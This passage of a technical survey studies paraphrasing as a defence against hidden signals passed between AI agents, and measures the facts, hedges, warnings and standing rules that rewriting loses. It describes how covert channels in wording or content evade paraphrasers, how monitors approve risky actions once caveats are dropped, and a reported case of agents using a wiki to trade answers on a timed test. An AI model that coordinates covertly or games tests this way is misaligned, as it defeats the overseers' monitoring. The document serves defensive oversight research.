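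Using another copy of the agents' own model as the paraphraser is convenient but hard to justify. Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 settled on the same simple coding scheme as a copy of itself about 56% of the time, and on the same complex one about 16% of the time. Those tests did not involve a paraphraser, but they suggest that copies of a model tend to choose similar signals. A model from another developer seems safer, although it may share some of those tendencies because developers train their models on much of the same text.

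An operator could also train a paraphraser specifically to expose or remove hidden signals. In a simple test in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), this approach reduced the receiver's advantage over a monitor.

The paraphraser's instructions matter as well as its ability. Roger and Greenblatt tried a plain version, which kept all the meaning, and a context-aware version, which was given the original question and kept only what was relevant to answering it. The context-aware version can strip out material that serves no honest purpose. In a team of agents, though, context-aware paraphrasing is partly summarising, so it could drop a limit on who may see the information, for the same reason a summary could.

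For most teams, a sensible starting point is to paraphrase with a somewhat weaker model from a different developer, instructed to keep all the content. Before relying on it, the operator should test it on the team's own warnings and technical messages, because a model that paraphrases essays well may still fail on messages about a database migration.

### Paraphrasing as a diagnostic

An operator can also use paraphrasing to test whether agents depend on particular wording, by running the same work with the original text and with a paraphrase. If performance stays the same, little of it depended on the wording.

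Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, developed a measure based on this idea for a model's own reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini reword the chain of thought at the same length, and compared the probability of the model's original answer before and after the change:

> Paraphrasability = (log p_after − log p_before) / −(log p_after + log p_before)

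A score near 0 means the paraphrase made little difference. The score approaches −1 as the paraphrase makes the original answer very unlikely. To test the measure, Liu and colleagues trained models to reason in a code, and it distinguished these models from healthy ones. Scores were similar when Gemini 2.0 Flash did the paraphrasing.

The score is not a percentage loss and can look alarming when little has changed. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the score is −0.36, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 gives only −0.14. Liu and colleagues therefore compare a model's scores with those from a healthy version of it. An operator who cannot see the model's probabilities can compare task success instead, but will need more trials to detect a small effect.

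A score near 0 is uninformative if the model ignored the text altogether. Liu and colleagues therefore separately measure how much the answer depends on having any reasoning at all. The equivalent for messages is to withhold the message, as Zhu did. If the receiver does equally well with the original, a paraphrase and no message, the test shows that the message was unnecessary, but not whether it contained a hidden signal.

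Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025, reported in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic then trained one copy of the underlying model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had nearly the same accuracy on 1,500 attempts at mathematics problems. Training on empty reasoning gave poor results, so the reasoning did matter.

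In the discussion below the report, the author roughly estimated how much hidden reasoning the test could have missed. If paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of any link between the text's style and its hidden content, hidden reasoning could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with more than 50 for the visible reasoning as a whole. This is good evidence that the model did not depend heavily on a code in its wording when it solved these problems.

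The experiment provides much less evidence about other situations. The model had no obvious reason to conceal anything while solving mathematics problems, and the experiment involved one model's reasoning, not messages between agents. The test's most important limitation is that it misses signals carried by meaning. If a model encodes a signal in its choice of what to mention, paraphrasing preserves the signal and the model passes. A model can also pass if the paraphrases change its wording in a reversible way, because a model trained on them can learn the new version of the code. Anthropic tried to avoid this by asking for a standard style and adding random variation.

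One commenter also worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might recognise and preserve a code used by its successor. The author thought this very unlikely but agreed that using other paraphrasers would have made the test better.

A fall in performance is also ambiguous. The paraphraser may have broken a code, but it may also have dropped a necessary detail or written in a style that distracts the model. In an exploratory trial at Anthropic, asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks, without any paraphrasing, reduced accuracy by 7%. An operator who sees a drop should check a sample of the paraphrases for lost content and try a version that changes only the format. If neither explains the drop, the operator should examine the original wording more closely.

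### Signals that a paraphraser cannot reach

Even a flawless paraphraser changes only the text that passes through it. Agents may also share files, a database or a calendar, so rewriting only their messages leaves these other channels open to covert coordination.

Agents may also communicate through a channel that the operator does not own. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. The remedy is to control where agents can read and write, and Motwani and colleagues suggest limiting them to a list of trusted outside services. Operators need to choose these services carefully, because an agent may be able to leave information for other agents on a service it is only supposed to read.

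## What paraphrasing costs in finished work and accurate facts

Paraphrasing is worthwhile only if the agents can still do their work with the reworded messages. Researchers have measured this by counting how often a team finishes its task and checking which facts remain in each message.

### Five small games

In the ChatDev system, agents with roles such as programmer and tester develop software by talking to one another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which ChatDev agents tried to write five small games. The agents attempted each game ten times with their messages unchanged, ten times with a paraphraser that had no context, and ten times with a paraphraser that knew the context. Each table cell gives the number of attempts with no paraphrasing, context-free paraphrasing and context-aware paraphrasing, in that order.

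| Game | Full successes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze generator | 2 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 6 / 5 | 4 / 3 / 5 |
| Painter | 7 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 0 | 2 / 6 / 9 |
| 2048 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 5 | 5 / 6 / 5 |
| Word expansion | 4 / 1 / 2 | 4 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 5 / 4 |
| Poker | 0 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 10 / 10 |
| All games | 15 / 4 / 3 | 19 / 16 / 14 | 16 / 30 / 33 |

Full successes fell from 30% of attempts to 8% with context-free paraphrasing and 6% with context-aware paraphrasing. Failures roughly doubled, from 32% to 60% and 66% respectively.

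A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but two of the games account for most of it. Painter accounted for 7 of the 15 full successes without paraphrasing, but fully succeeded only once in 20 attempts with it. No Poker attempt fully succeeded, but 7 of 10 partly worked without paraphrasing and none did with it. In the other three games together, failures rose only from 11 in 30 to 14 in 30 under either kind of paraphrasing, which could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that paraphrasing can badly disrupt a team, but it doesn't reliably show how much paraphrasing would disrupt a different team or task.

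The case study does not name the models, quote the paraphraser's instructions or define a partial success. The models were weak by current standards, since they fully succeeded in fewer than a third of attempts even without paraphrasing. A stronger team might recover from a garbled message by asking the sender to explain it, but it might also take on longer jobs, in which more messages have to arrive intact.

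Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that simple paraphrasing is an unacceptable trade-off because it harms performance and leaves covert channels open. The game results support only the claim about performance, since they include no measure of hidden information. The claim about covert channels is consistent with the argument by Motwani and colleagues that paraphrasing cannot remove a signal carried by the choice of content.

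### Why context did not rescue the games

Telling the paraphraser about the task made no clear difference, with three full successes when it had this context and four when it didn't. With numbers this small, the experiment might have missed a change of about ten percentage points in the success rate in either direction.

If context really made no difference, one plausible reason is that a paraphraser needs to know more than the conversation. Suppose a programmer has written a function called "draw_board" and a tester asks for a change to it. If the paraphraser calls it "the grid-drawing function", the description is accurate, but the programmer may write a new function instead of changing the old one. To avoid this, the paraphraser would have to know what the code currently contains, or know to copy names exactly.

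Context can also encourage a paraphraser to cut text, as it did in the version that Roger and Greenblatt tried, and a later agent may need that text. Other agents may also misunderstand a later mention of "the second fix I suggested" if they read a different version of the suggestion. The case study does not compare individual messages, so it cannot separate these explanations.

### A light and an aggressive paraphraser

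Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues examined the reworded texts themselves in an appendix to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They trained a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, both to summarise loan applications and to decide from a summary whether to accept the application. In their data, the right answer was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. The summaries did not state the applicant's nationality, but the model learned in training to signal it. The financial facts alone gave the right answer only about 70% of the time, so a much higher score meant that the model was picking up the signal.

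The experiment covered six signals, two each in formatting, wording and meaning. For each signal, the original model, without the extra training, paraphrased 1,000 new summaries under two sets of instructions. The light instructions, adapted from Anthropic's 2025 test on mathematical reasoning, were to keep every detail and not shorten the text. The aggressive instructions were to disrupt every possible hidden channel while keeping the content. Most paraphrases were within about 15% of the original length, so the results reflect paraphrasing rather than summarising.

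Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 originals with their paraphrases for each signal and each set of instructions. The model checked whether the paraphraser had changed financial facts or employment details, or had added or dropped information. Given the originals, the receiver made the right decision every time.

| Where the signal was | Receiver's accuracy, light | Receiver's accuracy, aggressive | Content kept, light | Content kept, aggressive |
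|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 100% | 61% | 98% | 88% |
| Lists | 96% | 74% | 96% | 88% |
| Choice of term | 84% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| Sentence structure | 50% | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Topics covered | 100% | 95% | 97% | 81% |
| Favourable or unfavourable slant | 100% | 100% | 94% | 86% |

Overall, the light paraphraser kept the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. If errors were independent, the light paraphraser would damage the content of at least one message in a ten-message job about 26% of the time, and the aggressive one would do so about 83% of the time.

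The 38% in the third row makes paraphrasing look more successful than it was. A receiver that guessed would be right about half the time, so a score well below that probably means the paraphrase still depended on the original wording, but in a way that misled the receiver. A receiver that learned to reverse its reading would be right 62% of the time.

The same model wrote the paraphrases and judged the content, so it may have missed mistakes it tends to make.

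### The control with nothing hidden

To distinguish damage to the facts from damage to the signal, Anwar and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 1,500 ordinary summaries with no signal. They then tested it on 2,000 ordinary summaries and on paraphrases of them. Any drop in accuracy on the paraphrases had to come from damage to the content. The test did not rely on a model to judge whether two texts matched.

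| What the model read | All applications | Correct answer was "accept" | Correct answer was "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Light paraphrases | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive paraphrases | 66% | 74% | 59% |

The aggressive paraphraser lowered overall accuracy by three points, which an operator who looked only at that figure might well accept. But it also changed which mistakes the model made. The model now accepted 41 of every hundred applications it should have rejected, up from 33.

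Even this understates the damage, because the correct answer contradicted the applicant's finances in 30% of cases. If those contradictions were equally common among acceptances and rejections, the figures imply that the model rejected roughly 95% of financially weak applications when it read the originals but only about 84% when it read the aggressive paraphrases.

Anwar and colleagues found the reason in the damaged texts, where vague wording and missing details had weakened the evidence against the applicant, such as high expenses or negative cash flow. Precise unfavourable figures serve as warnings to a loan officer, and the aggressive paraphraser tended to soften them. An operator testing a paraphraser should therefore count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.

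### Facts that survive paraphrasing badly

The first four errors below come from the aggressive loan paraphrases. The last appeared when Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol reword one-sentence security updates.

| Original | Paraphrase | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $11,457 | More than $11,000 | An exact amount became a lower limit |
| Annual expenses of $18,742 | Monthly expenditures of $18,742 | The yearly total became twelve times too large |
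| 12 years | A decade and a half | Three years appeared from nowhere |
| Full-time | Permanent | Working hours became length of contract |
| Logs available for review | Logs under active review | A possible task became one in progress |

All five paraphrases read naturally, so a person who saw only the new version would have no reason to doubt it. Simple automatic checks would also miss some of the errors. A program that compares the digits in the two texts would catch the missing amount in the first row but not the wrong period in the second, because the number there is correct.

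Quantities, technical terms and statements about status are risky to paraphrase because their near-synonyms mean something different. Code, identifiers and exact commands are even riskier, because a program given a slightly altered file name may act on the wrong file. None of these experiments counted errors in code or commands separately, although such errors may explain some of the failures in ChatDev.

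Errors also accumulate when a text passes through several rewriters. In another experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humor. After each rewrite, it answered ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. A current paraphraser would probably lose less, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and restyling an article gives a model more freedom than paraphrasing a message. Operators can avoid some of the loss by storing the original message and paraphrasing it at every step instead of the previous paraphrase.

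### Signal removed against facts kept

Whether aggressive paraphrasing is worth the damage depends on where the signal is. It did almost nothing to stop signals carried by a summary's meaning. It damaged 14% of the summaries that carried the signal in their slant and 19% of those that carried it in their choice of topics, yet the receiver still made the right decision at least 95% of the time.

Anwar and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the receiver with the model that had never learned any signal. Damage that hurts both models equally cancels out, leaving the receiver's advantage from the signal. Aggressive paraphrasing reduced that advantage from 48 to 42 percentage points for the topics covered and left it essentially unchanged for slant, at 28 points before and 30 after.

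Aggressive paraphrasing disrupted the formatting signals without fully removing them, and it damaged 12% of those summaries. An operator can remove the signals more simply with a short program that puts every heading and list into one standard form without rewording any facts. The program should keep numbered steps in order.

Paraphrasing is hardest to judge when the signal is in the wording. When the signal was in sentence structure, light paraphrasing reduced the receiver to guessing and kept the content in all 100 pairs examined. The paraphraser's standard style apparently happened to remove the feature that carried the signal. When the signal was in the choice of term, light paraphrasing left most of the signal in place, and aggressive paraphrasing damaged about a quarter of the summaries.

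Anwar and colleagues attribute the damage to how heavily the text was rewritten. That fits the difference between the two paraphrasers, but not the differences among the six signals. In the aggressive paraphrases of slanted summaries, 83% of adjacent word pairs were new, yet 86% of the paraphrases kept the content. Where the signal was in the topics covered, only 68% of word pairs were new, and 81% of the paraphrases kept the content. So a paraphraser may be able to reword a text heavily and still keep its facts, if it can identify the details it must copy.

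The experiment is only a limited guide to real teams. Anwar and colleagues planted the signals through training, and a code that agents developed for themselves might be less regular and easier to break. The results therefore show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it will. The experiment also used one fairly small model, and its loan summaries contain more figures than many messages between agents.

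### Whether newer paraphrasers do better

In the Sol updates, a 2026 model changed the facts even though its task looked easy. Sol had to reword a single sentence, and it could see the four-sentence public report that the sentence summarised. According to the report, logs were available for review, but 45 of Sol's 160 paraphrases described logs that were available or awaiting review as under active review. A customer may assume from this that somebody is already looking at them. As in ChatDev, access to the context did not prevent the mistake.

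In a stricter check, Dineen and colleagues found that the original and the paraphrase stated the same facts, and neither went beyond the report, in only 28 of 160 cases. Sol did not necessarily damage the other 132 messages, because many of the originals already contained unsupported claims. The receiver identified the sender's secret in 12 of the 28 faithful cases (43%), compared with 45% of all cases. In this small sample, the factual changes do not seem to have disrupted the signal any more than faithful paraphrasing did.

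None of these experiments gave the same messages to an older and a newer paraphraser, so they don't show whether the trade-off has improved. Sol's error rate can't be compared with the loan figures because its paraphrases had to be 12 to 20 words long, which left little room to change the wording without changing the meaning.

There is also evidence that some paraphrasing does no harm. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a rule for groups of agents that reason together, which sends each agent the evidence sentences it lacks, without repeats. Neutral paraphrases of those sentences did not reduce the group's accuracy. Passing on the sender's own sentence did, because it also carried the sender's preferred answer. A single factual sentence without any argument is probably among the easiest things to paraphrase. The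 ChatDev agents' messages were probably much harder, because developing software involves code, requests and references to earlier work.

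## How rewritten statements gain certainty and lose detail

A paraphrase can keep every fact in a message but change how certain it sounds. In one report, a radiologist gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an enlarged space behind a patient's breastbone. When Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence, it stated that the disease had caused the enlarged space. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the patient doesn't have.

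Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this example in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They use the term certainty distortion for a meaningful change in expressed certainty during a rewrite that should preserve meaning.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c be the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The change caused by a rewrite is then:

> δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the original. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. A rewrite that states a guess as fact counts as distorted even if the guess is correct.

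Earlier automatic measures scored each text separately and gave nearly everything a high score, which hid small changes. Belem and colleagues had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each original with its rewrite. They labeled the texts A and B without indicating which was the original, and the model chose from a five-point scale running from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged each pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

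To check this judge, 129 people rated pairs from a set of 240. They agreed with one another only weakly, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. The judge therefore tracks the average human rating better than a typical person does, but still imprecisely.

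The rate also includes pairs that the judge found only slightly different, so the exact percentages are somewhat unreliable. The balance between increases and decreases is more reliable because random errors by the judge would add to both and make them look more equal than they are.

### Scientific findings and radiology reports

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They chose half of the radiology sentences for wording such as "suggests". The percentages below are for paraphrasing single sentences. The ratios also cover rewriting findings as news and simplifying radiology sentences for patients.

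| Model | Findings: certainty changed | Findings: increases per decrease | Radiology: certainty changed | Radiology: increases per decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 0.9 | 25.8% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 1.5 | 29.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 1.7 | 24.3% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 2.0 | 31.1% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 1.0 | 38.3% | 0.6 |

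In both fields, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama was the clearest exception. In radiology, it lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

When Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50 to 75% of the least certain findings and lowered it in only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. Tentative claims have more room to become surer, but this doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Operators should therefore expect the most trouble with messages that express doubt.

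The models changed the certainty of findings more often when asked to write in a particular style. When they rewrote findings as news, they changed it in 44.3 to 75.3% of cases. Claude and Gemini tended to follow the conventions of science journalism, using stronger verbs such as "discovered". An instruction to make agents' messages crisp and direct might have a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

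The radiology figures may be more relevant to messages between agents. Belem and colleagues suggest that models know many scientific claims from training and fall back on familiar phrasings, but can't do this when describing a particular patient. A reviewer's remark about one company's migration is also specific to a single case.

### Decoding, instructions and larger models

In the main tests, the models picked each word partly at random, as chatbots usually do. Belem and colleagues repeated the tests with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. Operators often choose this setting because it makes a rewriter more predictable. In the repeated tests, distortion rose by 9 to 20%, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty.

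Better instructions helped somewhat. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, then also to add nothing unsupported, and finally to keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the average share of paraphrased findings that expressed the wrong degree of certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases in certainty accounted for most of the improvement, falling from 26.7% to 19.4% of paraphrases. Increases and decreases were then about equally common, so an operator who looked only at the average change in certainty would see almost no bias and could easily conclude that the problem had gone away.

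Using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of radiology sentences, only slightly fewer than the much smaller Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, 11.1%, but it was also the judge. An older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, so bias in the judge probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Repeated rewriting

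Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. For radiology sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed about the same. If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of raising certainty, about 67% of sentences would have been affected after five, so either some sentences are much more likely than others to gain certainty or later paraphrases reversed some of the increases.

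Summarising seems to remove doubts faster. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts along chains of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told each agent to share "the important parts" with the next. A 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words. On average, 8.8 of its 26 tracked details survived, and the name of the city always did. Hedges had a half-life of one step, but this figure is rough because the article contained only two.

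Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The tentative versions became more certain, as in most of the paraphrasing results, but the assertive ones became less certain, possibly because some used extreme phrases such as "mathematical fact", which a model is likely to tone down.

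Repeated rewriting also changes facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a passing car. In the version produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined, and in the version after 100 rounds, a small car received compensation. Chains through French lost facts much more slowly than chains through Thai. When each round went through four languages and used two models, only about 5% of the facts matched the original by the tenth round.

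Mohamed and colleagues also had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles, a milder test than translation, with instructions to keep the full meaning. Accuracy fell steadily and had not levelled off after 100 rounds. A chain that mixed three models did worst.

In the translation chains, stricter instructions preserved more facts, and so did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Greedy decoding had the opposite effect on certainty. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed, but an operator who lowers the temperature to protect facts should check separately whether doubts are preserved too.

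*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use language models to simulate human societies, repeated an earlier experiment in which 15 agents passed a message down a line. The earlier instructions told the agents to be as accurate as possible. Without that phrase, the message lost its resemblance to the original significantly faster, and the decline was not significantly different from that in chains of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. The test scored overall similarity of meaning, which a missing "may" would probably barely affect.

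Capable models can preserve facts very well when their instructions are strict. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) used synthetic task handoffs with twelve facts each, including deadlines and prohibitions, and every agent had to restate the complete handoff. After six steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats, and it kept all of them in ordinary prose when told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 61 to 82%, depending on the format.

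Much of the difference from Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains probably comes from the task, because an agent that has to pick out what is important will leave things out. Zeng's questions tested facts and not how sure the sender was, so a handoff could score perfectly even if it dropped the sender's doubts. Zeng also found that once a wrong name entered a message, it survived three further steps in 83 to 100% of the weak model's chains, so later rewriters can't be expected to repair an earlier mistake.

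### How a monitor comes to misjudge a risk

A monitor that can examine only a few alerts a day may prioritize the warning about the migration over a much more likely danger if a rewrite changes "may delete" to "deletes". If the rewrite leaves out the possible deletion, the monitor may not examine the message at all.

When rewriting moves statements towards moderate certainty, it causes a different mistake. Suppose another reviewer has established that a clean-up script will delete the billing archive. If both warnings reach the monitor as "could delete", the monitor can't tell that the second is more urgent.

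Added certainty is most dangerous when a statement is reassuring. If "the backup appears complete" becomes "the backup is complete", the executor has no reason to check again. An operator who checks only whether warnings are preserved would miss this change, because the original sentence didn't look like a warning.

### Certainty in messages between agents

Belem and colleagues rewrote sentences from documents, and in the chain experiments, agents passed along texts they didn't need for a job. None of these experiments shows how often rewriting causes a working team of agents to misjudge a risk. Two other studies from 2026 come closer by testing what happens when an agent or monitor has to make a decision, although both use constructed tasks.

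Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied messages in which a planner claims authorisation for an action and a label marks the claim as unverified. Summarisers dropped the unverified status in 10 to 13% of outputs, and models that compressed messages into memory notes dropped it in 36 to 90%. Hu then gave monitors 40 risky actions, with and without the wording that marked the claim as unverified. Removing that wording raised approval from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mistral-7B approved every action with or without it.

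Three monitors approved at most 5% of risky actions when the label was intact, but between 57% and 81% after a full chain with a summariser and a memory step. The label had also made them cautious about safe requests. They rejected about half or more of these when it was intact and none after the chain.

A better summariser kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43 to 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to state the authorisation first and move the caveat to the end. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes the same general danger, where a statement of uncertainty remains in the text but is no longer connected to what it qualifies. It is therefore safer to write "The migration may delete customer records" than "The migration deletes customer records. Not confirmed."

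The choice of hedge also affects how models act on a statement. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested an agent that decides on access requests using a stored note that was wrong about a user's access rights. When the note stated flatly that the user was an administrator, all five models granted 81% of the requests. With "probably", two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24 to 40%. With "reportedly", four of the five models still granted 81%. Hu similarly found that the label "requester-reported" made monitors less cautious than "unverified" did. Replacing "this may be safe" with "the reviewer reports that this is safe" adds a source but removes most of the doubt.

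Kwon tested two commercial memory products, and both turned hedged remarks into flat facts in every phrasing tried. What the products do is closer to summarising than to paraphrasing, because they extract facts from a conversation and discard the rest. An instruction to preserve the speaker's hedging reduced wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements the speaker had made confidently.

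Three models made no wrong grants when they could also check Alice's access rights in a reliable directory. An executor could check a backup in much the same way.

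## How warnings and standing rules are lost between agents

A rewriter can keep every fact in a warning, with the right degree of certainty, and still leave the executor free to ignore it. Suppose a planner condenses the reviewer's message about the migration to "Run the migration tonight. The database owner's backup confirmation can follow." This version mentions the owner, the backup and the confirmation, but it lets the executor run the migration before the owner confirms the backup, which the reviewer had forbidden.

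Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this a loss of "operational force". By their definition, a rule has this force only if the agent can see it when acting, it stays attached to the authority for the action, something can check the action's effects against it, and an investigator can later reconstruct how it applied. In one of their examples, an instruction not to delete files outside a certain folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files". Their paper is mainly an argument, and the measurements come from other work, nearly all of it on summarising and re-planning rather than paraphrasing at equal length.

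### Mentioned but no longer binding

The migration warning has three of the four fields that Sun and colleagues use: a stop status ("do not run it"), a prerequisite (a confirmed backup) and a responsible person (the database owner). It lacks the fourth, a fallback, which could be "ask the owner for confirmation".

To find out how handoffs damage these fields, Sun and colleagues invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document with an outside party, that each lacked an approval or other prerequisite. A reviewer with the full policy identified the problem, a model wrote a handoff, and an executor that could not see the policy chose an action. The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The reviewer was right in every episode and the permissions never changed, so a later mistake could not be due to the reviewer missing the problem or to a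 new approval.

In 336 control episodes, the handoff carried the warning forward directly, no warning lost its force, and no executor chose a forbidden action. In the other episodes, the model wrote the handoff under a condition that might weaken the warning. Sun and colleagues counted a warning as disabled if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, omitted it, or lost details the executor needed.

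| What happened to the warning | Warnings disabled | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Carried forward directly (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, with a fixed format for the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Set beside a similar case or past exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Folded into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described as low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
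| Compressed several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated compression disabled more warnings than passing responsibility downstream did, yet it led to only about half as many forbidden actions. The two results can differ because the first column describes the text of the handoff and the second describes what one executor did with it. For example, a handoff that no longer names the responsible person counts as damaged even if the executor stops anyway.

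The kind of damage probably matters too. Repeated compression removed the stop status from 86.1% of handoffs but the fallback from only 54.2%, so nearly half still gave the executor a permitted action. Passing responsibility downstream gives the executor a reason to go ahead. In one example, the handoff didn't say who should give approval and included a memory note that looked like authorisation.

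These percentages do not estimate how often ordinary planners disable warnings. The conditions pushed the handoff writer towards particular mistakes, and a single response simulated all the steps of the repeated compression. The executor also had instructions to trust the handoff and not to stop merely because of a caveat, so a more suspicious executor might have committed fewer violations.

Results varied a lot between models. Across all conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose forbidden actions in 43.1% of episodes without extended reasoning and 58.3% with it. GPT-5.4-mini never did, although 22.7% of its handoffs had disabled the warning. The pattern also appeared in small tests with two common agent frameworks. When the handoff left the approval to the next agent, executors chose the forbidden action in six of eight episodes with AutoGen and five of eight with LangGraph.

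### Repairing the message or checking the action

An operator can restore a lost warning or make the executor more careful. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, running each one through two executor set-ups.

| Change | Executor recognised the warning | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
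| Restore all except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Tell the executor to check for authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Tell it strictly to require authorisation | 85.9% | 0% |

The prompt to check authorisation reduced forbidden actions nearly as much as the full repair, but it left the text unchanged, and 95.3% of the handoffs still had a disabled warning. In the migration example, a careful executor would wait for the backup, but another agent working from the same handoff might tell the client that the migration will run tonight. An operator who counted only forbidden actions would see the safe outcome and not notice that the planner had damaged the message.

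A separate test with freshly written handoffs compared the effect of adding each field on its own. Executors chose the forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes with no repair, 73.4% with only the prerequisite added, 21.9% with only the responsible person, 10.9% with only the fallback and 0% with only the stop status. An executor that reads "a backup confirmation is outstanding" may well run the migration anyway, so "do not run it" is the most important phrase for a rewriter to keep.

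The stop status alone is still a poor warning, because it doesn't include instructions for finishing the job. The repairs may also have been unusually effective, because besides adding sentences, they updated status labels in the handoff and, where they restored the fallback, replaced the recommended action. Adding the same sentences to an ordinary message might have less effect.

### Standing rules in one agent's history

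A warning usually concerns one action, while a standing rule applies for the whole job. An agent told never to email anyone outside the company must still follow that rule hours later, when most of its conversation may no longer fit into the model's input. The usual solution is compaction, where a model replaces the older history with a summary.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how compaction affects such rules. Each session stated a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work, and ended with a request that conflicted with the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, for example by looking at the address on an email. The test covered seven models and nine rules in 1,323 episodes.

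No agent broke a rule when it could see the whole history. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30% overall and to 59% for the two worst models. Agents that had never received the rule broke it 47% of the time, so compaction removed much of the rule's effect.

The violations came almost entirely from sessions where the summary had lost the rule. A model judged whether each summary still contained it, across ordinary compaction and two variants with adversarial content. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. A further test with one model, GLM-5.1, made text length an unlikely cause. The model obeyed the rule in a long, uncompressed history, but broke it 60% of the time after Chen removed it from a summary. It stopped breaking the rule once Chen put it back.

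Violations rose by 50 percentage points for five rules specific to one organisation, such as spending limits and the ban on outside email, but by only 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models usually refuse to disclose such numbers even without a reminder, but they can't apply a company's spending limit unless it is in their context. An operator who tests a rewriter with obviously dangerous requests could therefore get reassuring results even if the rewriter drops most of the company's own rules.

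### What carries over to messages between agents

Chen's agents read summaries of their own histories rather than messages from other agents. In one part of the work, though, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, which is close to a handoff. The table shows violations of the five organisational rules, with 15 episodes in each cell.

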